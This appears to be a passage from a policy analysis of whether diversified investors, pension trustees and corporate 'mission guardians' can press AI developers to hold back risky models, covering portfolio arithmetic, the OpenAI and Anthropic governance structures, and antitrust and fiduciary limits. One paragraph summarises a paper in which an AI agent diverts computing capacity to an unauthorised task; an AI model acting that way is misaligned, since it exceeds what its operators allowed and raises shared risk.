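| Less output | BP dropped its cut; Shell sold fields; Chevron grew after a majority vote | Low prices at first, then high prices and other shareholders |

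Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit falls between the last two rows, since it cost some revenue without shrinking the business.

The mining campaign would be the easiest to copy. Investors could ask every AI developer at once which test results would lead it to halt a release, and publish the answers. Having the chief executive sign each answer would make a careless one riskier. The request would cost little, and because every competitor would receive it, none would be at a disadvantage for replying.

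But the mining companies had advantages that AI developers lack. Engineers broadly agreed on what makes a dam dangerous and how to build a safer one, so the companies knew what they were being asked to do. AI researchers don't agree on which test result should stop a release. A developer may also replace its best model within months of describing it, while a dam stays where it is. A dam collapse kills the owner's workers and shuts its mine, but a misused AI model may mostly harm people with no connection to the developer.

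Reputation helps investors influence the big AI developers, which sell to consumers and compete for employees who care how the company behaves. Dimson, Karakaş and Li found that reputation mattered most for environmental and social requests. The developers also have the money to make almost any change that doesn't slow them down.

Oil is the best guide to shareholder requests that would slow AI developers down. BP promised to cut production when oil was cheap and the cost of keeping the promise seemed low. A developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model would be hard to keep when the model was most valuable and competitors were about to release their own. If the developer did hold back, customers could move to those competitors, much as Shell's oilfields went to ConocoPhillips. Investors could try to prevent this by asking every company in the industry to hold back at once, but a lawsuit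 accusing BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of suppressing coal production shows the legal danger.

Engine No. 1's method, a contested board election, cannot work at companies whose founders control the vote. It could work at Microsoft or Amazon, where a small investor with a good argument could win over the large asset managers. But Engine No. 1 won at Exxon by arguing that the board was losing shareholders' money, and an investor could make that argument far more easily against an AI developer that paused than against one that raced ahead. Elliott made a similar argument against BP after BP shrank its oil business and fell behind its rivals.

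## Whether diversified investors gain when AI companies hold back

Elliott could profit from BP's return to oil even if the extra emissions hurt other companies. A universal owner also holds shares in those companies and bears some of the damage, so supporters of universal ownership argue that it should want a company to give up profit when earning it would cost the rest of the portfolio more. If the same is true of AI, the largest shareholders of Microsoft and Alphabet have a financial reason to want both companies to hold back.

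### The argument as an inequality

The argument that diversified investors gain when companies hold back comes mostly from work on climate change. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, says a diversified owner should want to stop a harm if doing so costs the owner less than it saves across the owner's whole portfolio. In her example, BlackRock makes Exxon and Chevron cut emissions by 40%, and their shares fall by 20%. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two holdings, but the cut prevents an estimated $9.7 billion of climate damage to its portfolio, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

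Suppose an AI developer can either race to release a dangerous model or hold it back for a year. Let *G* be the extra profit from racing, *L* the loss that an AI disaster would cause all other companies, and *p* the amount by which racing raises the probability of that disaster. An investor owns a fraction *a* of the developer and a fraction *b* of everything else. The investor gains from restraint if

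*b* × *p* × *L* > *a* × *G*

In an invented example, racing earns the developer $200 billion and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost other companies $30 trillion. Racing therefore adds $300 billion to those companies' expected losses.

| Investor | Gain from racing | Expected loss | Result of racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owns 1% of the developer only | $2 billion | none | $2 billion better off |
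| Owns 1% of every company | $2 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion worse off |

The two investors own the same stake in the developer but want opposite things from it. Including damage to the developer itself would change little, because even if the disaster also wiped out the developer, worth say $3 trillion, the first investor's expected loss would rise by only $0.3 billion.

The result depends heavily on *p*. The universal owner breaks even when racing adds two thirds of a percentage point to the risk, so an investor who estimates half a point will want the developer to race, while one who estimates a full point will want it to stop. Nobody can measure the probability precisely enough to tell these estimates apart. Only the *added* probability counts, because holding back would gain the investor nothing if the disaster were just as likely either way.

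*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a market in which no investor is large enough to change the probability of a shared loss. Companies hand computing capacity to an AI agent, which can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, and more diversion across the economy makes the loss more likely. Investors account for their own exposure to it when they price AI capacity, but each treats its probability as fixed. Share prices can therefore reflect the danger even though no investor in the model has enough reason to reduce it, whereas an investor who owned a tenth of several developers might.

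### The gains reach the whole market too

The example leaves out what other companies gain from AI. In the survey of 800 institutions cited by Majority Action, 75% expected AI to bring a "profound increase in economic productivity" over the next decade. Let *B* be the value to other companies of having the better model a year sooner. An owner of the whole market then gains from restraint only if *pL* is greater than *G* + *B*. If *B* is $150 billion, racing is worth $350 billion against an expected loss of $300 billion, so that owner wants the developer to race.

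Supporters of restraint can fairly reply that a pause only postpones these gains. *B* is the value of one year's head start, not of AI as a whole, whereas the damage from a disaster could be permanent.

A second problem is that index funds now have much more to lose from restraint. According to UAO Research, which cites The Motley Fool, seven companies exposed to AI make up about 35% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about 12% a decade ago. If restraint lowered those companies' shares by 20%, a fund tracking the index would lose 7% of its value, compared with 2.4% a decade ago. To offset the 7% loss, the other companies in the index would have to gain nearly 11% from the restraint, whereas a decade ago a gain of less than 3% would have been enough.

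Index funds don't own the whole economy either. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2021) examined 167 index funds run by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street that held ExxonMobil. Their holdings were weighted too heavily toward energy companies, large companies and rich countries for the funds to bear the full cost of climate change. American funds probably have a similar bias toward AI developers. If a fund owned 1% of the developer in the example but only 0.6% of the companies a disaster would harm, it would gain $2 billion from racing, and its expected loss from a disaster would be $1.8 billion.

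*Hedging the Singularity*, a 2026 paper whose analysis and prose AI agents produced, argues that investors buy AI stocks partly as insurance against AI displacing them, which raises the stocks' prices. The insurance is incomplete because founders and early investors hold much of the relevant stock, and some of the companies that will benefit don't exist yet. The paper suggests that people may call for slowing AI partly because they lack full insurance. A pause would make the shares worth less, but it would also reduce the risk of displacement, so investors who hold them as insurance don't clearly have a reason to favor racing.

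The choice of discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money, matters less for AI than for climate change because an AI disaster could come much sooner. Tallarita calculates that an owner of 1% of the economy would pay up to $777 million today to avoid $1 trillion of climate losses in 2150 if it discounted them at 2% a year, a rate that might suit society as a whole. At the 7% typical of private investors, it would pay only $1.6 million. If the $300 billion expected loss from AI in the example lay ten years ahead, it would be worth $246 billion today at 2% and about $153 billion at 7%. This gap is far smaller, but it still changes the universal owner's answer. Racing earns $200 billion, so the owner would lose by racing if it discounted at 2% and gain if it discounted at 7%.

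### Losses that no portfolio records

The inequality counts only companies' financial losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to prevent them. Universal ownership corrects this only when the third party is another company in the portfolio. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, point out that universal owners have no financial incentive to prevent harm to individuals, or harm to companies that can pass the cost on to customers.

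Counting only losses to the portfolio makes the argument almost absurd for the worst outcomes. Norway's fund has about $1.7 trillion in shares and owns about 1.5% of all listed companies, so the world's listed companies are worth roughly $110 trillion. An investor who counted only the portfolio would treat the death of everyone on Earth as a loss of that size, or about $13,000 per person. The people whose savings a fund invests would not accept that valuation, but its mandate usually concerns their money.

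Some harms from AI would even benefit diversified investors. If AI let companies replace workers and keep the wages as profit, an investor with shares in every company would be richer, at least until the lost wages reduced sales. At least one pension fund, Railpen, considers more than this financial gain and wants companies to be accountable for job losses.

Even an investor who wanted to estimate *L* would have trouble. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies, and an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000, did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. The companies that did acknowledge risks mostly described operational problems such as discrimination, and hardly mentioned the risks that experts considered most severe. An opinion article in Institutional Investor makes a related complaint about asset owners, saying that the risk of AI acting against its developers'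 intentions is "a different risk entirely" from bias and privacy.

### Who would do the work

BlackRock and Vanguard earn a fee on the value of their clients' portfolios, but the clients keep the gains. If a manager charged 0.1% a year and its clients gained $1 billion from a developer's restraint, the manager would earn another $1 million a year. Kahan and Rock think even such small fractions can matter at BlackRock's scale, and that universal owners have much stronger reasons to limit the harm a company causes than a shareholder who owns only that company.

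But the manager alone would pay for the campaign, while clients of every competing fund would share the benefit. Tallarita adds that index funds compete by keeping fees low, which leaves little money for such campaigns. Condon has since acknowledged this kind of obstacle. According to ECGI, a European corporate governance institute, she says that no single investor takes responsibility for overseeing companies.

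Managers who pick their own shares also have to worry about how their returns compare with those of other managers. An AI disaster that hit every portfolio would leave their ranking much the same, so helping to prevent one would gain a manager little by this measure. But a manager who avoided AI developers during a boom, or pressed one of its largest holdings into a costly pause, could fall behind within a year and lose clients.

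### When a rival takes the business

Kahan and Rock's most damaging objection to Condon's example is that if Exxon and Chevron pump less oil, other producers can pump more. BlackRock's gain disappears once those producers replace more than 35% of the emissions cut, and one study that Kahan and Rock cite estimated that other producers replace around 50% of a cut in oil production. Condon herself called the example an oversimplification that left out supply and demand.

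The AI example is about equally fragile. The universal owner loses from one developer's pause if rivals add back more than a third of the danger it removed. Customers can switch AI models more easily than the world can replace an oilfield, and the investor can't influence many of the rivals because they are private, foreign or controlled by a founder.

The objection applies much less to safety measures that don't turn customers away. Kahan and Rock use the example of an oil company that installs energy-efficient windows, which may not pay for themselves but give competitors no reason to emit more. Better protection against model theft, or a test that doesn't delay a model's release, would work the same way. A universal owner has a much stronger case for asking a developer for these measures than for asking it to stop.

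The argument also works better for defending a cautious company than for restraining a reckless one. Jeffrey Gordon, whose work Kahan and Rock discuss, gives the example of a large bank whose failure would damage the whole economy. If an activist wants the bank to take more risk, a diversified shareholder can oppose this by voting for the existing directors. The same investor could vote to keep the directors of an AI developer that had already decided to hold back, without having to design a pause or persuade the company to adopt one.

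### Owning both rivals

An investor that also owns the rival gets some of the lost business back. Suppose one developer in the example pauses and gives up $200 billion. A rival wins $120 billion of that and puts back 60% of the danger, so the pause avoids an expected loss of $120 billion instead of $300 billion. For an investor with a 1% stake in everything it owns, the results are:

| Investor owns | Profit lost | Expected loss avoided | Result of the pause |
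| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every company except the rival | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion worse off |
| Every company including the rival | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion better off |

A pause by one AI developer costs an investor less if the investor also owns shares in the rival, but the pause is no more effective, because the rival still races. To avoid the whole danger, the investor would have to persuade both developers to hold back, which could break competition law.

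*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the hurdle to slowing down into three parts: discounting of the future, harm that a developer's risk does to others, and the contest with rivals. An owner with equal stakes in every rival has no reason to care which one wins, so the contest should not affect its decisions. It would also count harm to the other companies it owns, but it would still discount the future and leave out harm to people. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two developers to sustain a slower pace. An investor with shares in both would therefore need a way to check that neither was secretly going ahead.

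OpenAI and Anthropic share many investors. A WIRED analysis reported by NDTV found almost 90, or about 42% of OpenAI's investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reported at least 95 in September, before Anthropic's IPO. The shared investors include the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund. Venture firms used to consider backing direct competitors a conflict of interest. Sound Ventures, one of the first to invest in both companies, asked the two chief executives for permission.

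These investors are unlikely to slow the race. They apparently bought into both companies to avoid missing the winner. A venture firm that specialises in technology may not care which developer wins, but it gains if both grow quickly, and it owns few of the banks and hospitals that an AI disaster might harm. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also hold stakes in both developers and sell them chips or cloud computing, so they would lose sales if both slowed down. The count of investors in both companies does not measure the size of their stakes, and some bought shares indirectly from employees or earlier investors.

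Research on airlines shows why an investor's other holdings matter. A 2018 study by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, which Kahan and Rock cite, found evidence that shared ownership of American airlines may have raised ticket prices. Later work by Azar and Vives attributed that result to common owners who were less diversified than universal owners. An investor with shares in several airlines gains from high fares, but a universal owner, who holds shares across the whole market, also owns the companies that pay them. Similarly, an investor with shares only in AI developers might welcome a slower race because it let the developers charge more, even if it made no one safer.

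Alex Friedman, a co-founder of Novata, wants asset owners to set one standard for every AI developer, so that companies that hold back don't lose out to rivals that don't. In the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, he argues that a calamity anywhere would cause losses throughout the portfolios of sovereign funds, public pension plans and endowments, which together manage more than $75 trillion. He proposes that they form a "capital compact" and invest only in companies that meet its rules on AI oversight. High-risk companies would have to pass independent safety audits, and a nonprofit would collect and publish data on the members' exposure to AI risks.

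This plan deals with the rival problem better than a campaign at one company, but only if nearly everyone joins. By Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, its members would have to make up more than 80% of the market, and investors who didn't join could still fund a developer that failed its audit. Friedman's precedent is also mixed. The Sullivan Principles set labour and civil rights standards for American companies in apartheid South Africa, but Leon Sullivan gave up on them after ten years and called for a boycott.

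### What investors have done with their money

In the survey that found 96% of institutions investing in AI, 63% called AI the biggest influence on their investment decisions over the next five years. This is consistent with the universal-owner argument, because an owner of the whole market has to own AI companies. The argument would have better support if investors pressed those companies to accept a loss for the sake of the portfolio, but so far they have hardly done so. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors and 60 interviews, and found that the field pays little attention to what investors could do.

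In June 2026, the police and fire pension fund of St. Clair Shores, Michigan, sued Microsoft over losses on the company's shares. *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund accused Microsoft of concealing both a slowdown in Azure's growth and the large sums it would need for AI infrastructure. The shares fell about 10% on January 29, the day after Microsoft reported its quarterly results, which reduced the company's value by roughly $357 billion. The fund sued on behalf of people who held the shares in the nine months before the fall.

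The lawsuit alleges deception, so it doesn't show that the fund wanted Microsoft to build less. A fund can seek damages for a fall in the share price and still worry about safety. But a fall of that size gives a board a strong reason to watch its AI spending. If Microsoft bought fewer chips as a result, it might train its next model later, as it would if investors had asked it to slow down for safety.

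Pressure to spend less would still be a poor substitute for pressure to be safe. It eases once AI earns enough to justify the cost, which may be when the models are most capable. It also gives a company reason to cut work that earns no revenue, such as safety research, and to release finished models sooner to recover their cost. If a dangerous model were cheap to train and very profitable, investors worried about safety would want the company to hold it back, but those worried about costs would not object.

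### Guardians who can overrule investors

If investors won't ask for restraint, a company can give other people the power to insist on it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls these people "self-appointed mission guardians". Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have let guardians override investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Guardians are usually criticized for giving in to investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that they can also go too far, harming both investors and their own mission.

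When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board with independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever securities in response. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, although Unilever also made an unpopular takeover bid in that period. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel, against the directors' wishes.

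The directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and had no duty to make a profit. They dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, at least partly over safety. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the other directors left the board. Several researchers with a reputation for caution later started competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it.

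Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's arrangement is less risky because a large enough majority of its stockholders can change the Long-Term Benefit Trust and so remove its trustees. They call this a "kill switch" and expect it to keep the trustees from straying too far from what investors will accept. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can protect the public, since companies without guardians will take the business that the others give up.

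The OpenAI case can just as easily support the opposite conclusion, that the guardians had too little power. Its directors had nearly complete legal authority and still lost within a week, because the company couldn't survive without its employees and depended heavily on Microsoft. The outcome also doesn't show that safety suffered, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under Altman if the board had never acted, or whether the cautious researchers would have left anyway. Fried and Reiter's sample is also tiny, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked for two decades before it failed.

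Fried and Reiter's general warning still holds despite this reply, because no charter can force employees to stay. But they measure harm to investors only by the losses of people who own shares in the guarded company. A universal owner might welcome a decision that cost OpenAI money but protected the rest of the owner's portfolio. Fried and Reiter concede that they don't know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors can't remove.

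Under OpenAI's 2025 structure, directors must ignore profit when they decide safety and security matters, and the nonprofit can appoint all of them. This gives OpenAI's board a stronger legal basis for holding back than Anthropic's board has, because Anthropic's directors must always weigh stockholders' interests too.

The venture capital firm Variant takes nearly the opposite view of the kill switch in *AI Governance*, arguing that a veto is of little use if the company can remove the people who hold it. Variant wants developers to specify in writing exactly when the veto applies, such as when a model passes a set risk threshold, so that a court could check whether the company complied. A precise trigger would also partly address Fried and Reiter's objection, because guardians would have less room to pursue their own causes.

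Public shareholders may not be able to use Anthropic's kill switch by themselves. The founders now have 50.1% of the general vote, so if the switch depends on that vote, it cannot be used without them. Fried and Reiter also expect stockholders to leave the trust alone when humanity is actually at risk. Directors would most need protection, though, when they had seen a danger that investors did not yet believe in.

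## Legal limits on investors asking rivals to slow down

A pause benefits a diversified investor most if every leading developer joins it, so investors who want one have reason to ask all the developers together. Suppose BlackRock, a state pension fund and a British pension fund wrote jointly to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, asking them to wait a year before training a more capable model. The investors would have to show that the request served the people whose money they manage. They could face a lawsuit for restricting competition, and BlackRock might have to file longer reports on its shareholdings.

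### What a trustee may weigh

Pension trustees have a fiduciary duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they hold. For private-sector plans in the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires trustees to act solely in members' interest and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable costs. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that "benefits" means financial benefits. A trustee who backed a pause only because it might save lives would probably breach that duty if the pause cost the plan money.

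Trustees have more freedom when the reason is financial. Under a 2022 rule from the Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, ESG matters can be relevant to an investment's risk and return, and trustees may consider them when they vote. In May 2025 the department told a federal appeals court that it would stop defending the rule and write a new one. In a December 2025 order on proxy advisers, President Trump also told the department to revise its rules for people who vote pension plans' shares. The department's 2020 rule, from Trump's first term, generally limited trustees to "pecuniary" (financial) factors. Even under that wording, a trustee could consider how an AI disaster would affect the plan's own investments.

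A trustee can also be sued over a manager's activism. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting BlackRock's ESG aims influence their retirement plan. The judge later found that the employees hadn't proved a financial loss.

ERISA doesn't cover state and local government funds, which include several of the funds most active on AI. California's constitution gives trustees of its public funds a duty much like ERISA's. Illinois directs its public funds to consider sustainability. A 2023 Florida law limits that state's public funds to financial factors in investing and voting. Florida's fund still has a policy of voting against directors over poor AI oversight, so even a strict financial test leaves some room to act on AI.

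British trustees can go a little further. In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, said they may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and acting on it wouldn't risk significant financial harm to the fund. An EU directive requires member states to let workplace pension funds consider the long-term effects of their investments on ESG factors, though the funds must still invest prudently and in members' interests.

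None of these rules bars trustees from considering market-wide risks, which pension funds have particular reason to worry about because they can't diversify them away. The main difficulty for trustees is showing that their own fund's request would reduce the danger enough to justify the lost profit. Courts mostly judge whether trustees reasoned carefully, not whether they turned out to be right, so a documented estimate would help even if the probability of a disaster is very uncertain.

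Asset managers also owe duties to their clients. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* says a manager must understand a client's objectives, vote in that client's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest. A manager can therefore more easily support restraint if the client wants it.

The duty to disclose conflicts of interest could matter for votes on AI proposals. In *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*, Bernd (2026) reports that a BlackRock executive called the data center boom a "generational" opportunity for the firm. If BlackRock expects to earn fees from financing data centers, its clients could reasonably ask whether that affects its votes on slowing AI.

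### The coal case

The closest legal precedent for a joint slowdown request is a lawsuit over coal production. On November 27, 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in federal court, and two more states joined later. The states said the asset managers had used their large stakes in competing coal companies to make them produce less, and that this raised prices.

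The suit relies on two federal statutes. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying shares when doing so may substantially lessen competition. It exempts investors who buy solely for investment and don't use the shares to reduce competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states called the managers' membership in climate groups "substantial evidence of a horizontal agreement", meaning one between competitors.

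The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement of interest on May 22, 2025, a brief in which the government gives its view of a case it isn't a party to. The agencies supported the states' argument, ESG Dive reports.

On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case continue. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists the conduct he treated as signs of coordination: the managers had joined climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, met with coal companies' management and voted alike on disclosure. He also pointed to their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". He held that, at this stage, the managers didn't qualify for the Clayton Act's exemption.

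A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Kernodle did not find that the managers had broken the law. BlackRock called the suit "an absurd theory that coal companies conspired with their shareholders", according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). The states may also struggle to prove that the managers caused the fall in output, since S&P Global (2025) found that broader economic and logistical forces appeared to have constrained American coal production.

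Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The *Stipulated Order of Dismissal of Vanguard with Prejudice* (2026), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, permanently ended the states' claims against it. For five years, when Vanguard votes its American funds' shares in American companies or talks to those companies, it must do so solely to further the financial interests of the funds' investors. It agreed to leave PRI, to avoid organisations that advocate specific output or emissions targets, and not to influence companies by threatening to sell their shares. It also agreed not to oppose directors as a way to change a company's environmental or social conduct, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026).

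These terms could affect AI even though the case was about coal. Vanguard is Microsoft's largest shareholder, and until early 2031 it can't threaten Microsoft's directors over the company's social conduct. It can still act on governance. A demand for a rule on withholding dangerous models could count as social conduct or governance, because it concerns both harm to the public and how the board manages risk.

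BlackRock and State Street were still fighting the suit in May 2026. They were asking the judge to narrow the claims, arguing that the path from their investments to retail electricity prices "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). A Democrat won the November 2026 election for Texas attorney general, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. That result could also change the case, but the other states could continue even if Texas withdrew.

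### How an AI slowdown would compare

In some ways the joint AI letter would be easier to challenge than the managers' conduct in the coal case. The states have to infer an agreement from what the managers did at around the same time, but a jointly signed letter would be written evidence of one. It would also openly ask competitors to slow down.

An agreement among the investors wouldn't prove that the developers had agreed to anything. If each developer ignored the letter or made its own decision, it would have a good defence. The legal risk would grow if the investors carried promises between the developers, for instance by telling Microsoft that Alphabet would wait if Microsoft did. A court could then treat the investors as the go-between in an agreement among rivals.

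Two decisions from September 2026 suggest how courts might treat the harm. One judge dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had colluded to hold back renewable energy and electric vehicles, finding the alleged conspiracy too distant from the higher energy bills (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge dismisses Michigan climate lawsuit against oil companies*). Another judge let customers pursue most of their claims that shale producers had agreed to slow production to raise prices (Law360, *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*). AI customers often buy directly from the developers, so the argument that the harm is too distant would probably protect an AI slowdown less than it might protect the coal investors.

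It would not be enough for the investors to say that they wanted safety and not higher prices. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering might be dangerous. The Court said that a defendant can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It would also not be enough to say that the slowdown affected research and not current sales. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

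A common safety standard is easier to defend legally than a common delay. If investors asked every developer to pass an independent test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, each could release its model as soon as it passed, and developers could compete to become safe faster. Courts generally weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they can still find one unlawful if companies rigged it to exclude a rival. A standard that no developer could meet for a year would look much more like an agreement to pause.

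Investors also reduce the risk by acting separately. BlackRock could ask Microsoft for a safety condition without discussing the request with Vanguard or making it depend on what Alphabet did. But if several managers joined the same campaign and then made the same request at the same time, a court might still infer an agreement, as Kernodle did from the coal allegations.

The safest way to seek an industry-wide slowdown is to ask the government for one, because American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying even when the resulting law would restrict competition. The investors in the example could jointly ask Congress to require a pause, but a private agreement to pause before Congress acts would not have the same protection.

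### Pressing a company from above 5%

Under ownership reporting rules, investors with more than 5% of a company can't file the short form, Schedule 13G, if they intend to influence control of the company. They must instead file the longer Schedule 13D, which discloses their plans, and keep it up to date. At Microsoft, the rule covers Vanguard and BlackRock but not State Street.

Under the SEC staff's February 2025 guidance, investors could explain their views and how those views might affect their votes. But they could lose the right to file the short form if they pressured a company by making their support for directors depend on a particular change, including one to its social or environmental policy. After the temporary cut in meetings that Almazora reports, BlackRock and Vanguard were more careful to listen and to avoid linking a request to a vote.

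In September 2026, SEC staff said that an investor doesn't lose the right to use the short form just by joining talks that a company requests about upcoming votes. But the next month, the SEC's report on Climate Action 100+ and the 2021 ExxonMobil election described how coalition members might become a "group", which must combine its members' holdings for the 5% test.

Hunter (2026), in *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*, explains that investors can form such a group without an explicit agreement. If coalition members vote together after the coalition has singled out an election, and try to influence each other's votes, that could be evidence of a group. Voting the same way independently isn't enough. A statement that each member decides alone counts only if the members behave that way. State Street and Geode each hold less than 5% of Microsoft, but together they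 hold 6.58% and would have to report as a group if they agreed how to vote.

Investors can ask for restraint whichever form they file. A fund with one large holding might accept the longer form, as activist hedge funds routinely do. For an index manager with stakes above 5% in many companies, the extra work could outweigh anything it expected to gain from a request about AI. A religious order with $2,000 of Microsoft stock doesn't have to file either form unless it joins a group whose combined stake exceeds 5%.

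### Which requests remain open

In the United States, the rules treat the main requests roughly as follows:

| Request | Fiduciary duty | Antitrust law | Short ownership form, for holders above 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish which test results would stop a release | Easy to defend as information about financial risk | Low risk if each investor asks alone | Probably safe without a threat to directors |
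| Adopt a safety condition at one company | Needs evidence that clients would benefit | Low risk if it doesn't depend on rivals | At risk if the investor ties its votes to the condition |
| Support regulation of every developer | Allowed if it would protect clients' investments | Joint lobbying is generally protected | Usually unaffected |
| Ask several rivals to slow together | Hard to defend without strong evidence | High risk | At risk, and the investors may form a group |

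Even a request for disclosure may carry legal risk. The states in the coal case allege that the managers pressed companies to disclose future output, which could help competitors coordinate. Investors would therefore be safer asking a developer for its safety thresholds than for its release dates or planned computing power.

### Protecting competition or disabling owners

The states argue that these limits protect consumers. The Texas Attorney General accused the managers of forming "a cartel to rig the coal market" and said their conduct had hurt buyers. The concern is serious for AI too. If three asset managers could slow every leading developer, they would be making a major decision for the public with other people's money. They could also be wrong about the danger, or help developers raise prices while claiming to make AI safer.

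Others argue that the law now stops responsible owners from using the methods most likely to work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says Vanguard gave up its best means of changing companies' behavior, and that antitrust law should not give business "impunity for social harms". Some prominent conservatives also criticised the coal case. S&P Global reports that they feared it could force the managers to sell their coal shares, or prompt lawsuits against the coal companies.

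The states have the stronger argument against a private deal to cut output, because regulators can impose a pause under public scrutiny and investors are free to lobby for one. Their argument is weaker against votes on disclosure or threats to oppose a careless board, since these leave competitors free to make their own decisions. The coal case and Vanguard's settlement still discourage investors from doing either.

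The same investors would face much less antitrust risk if they jointly asked every developer to build faster, because they would be asking for more output. The same ownership reporting rules would still apply.
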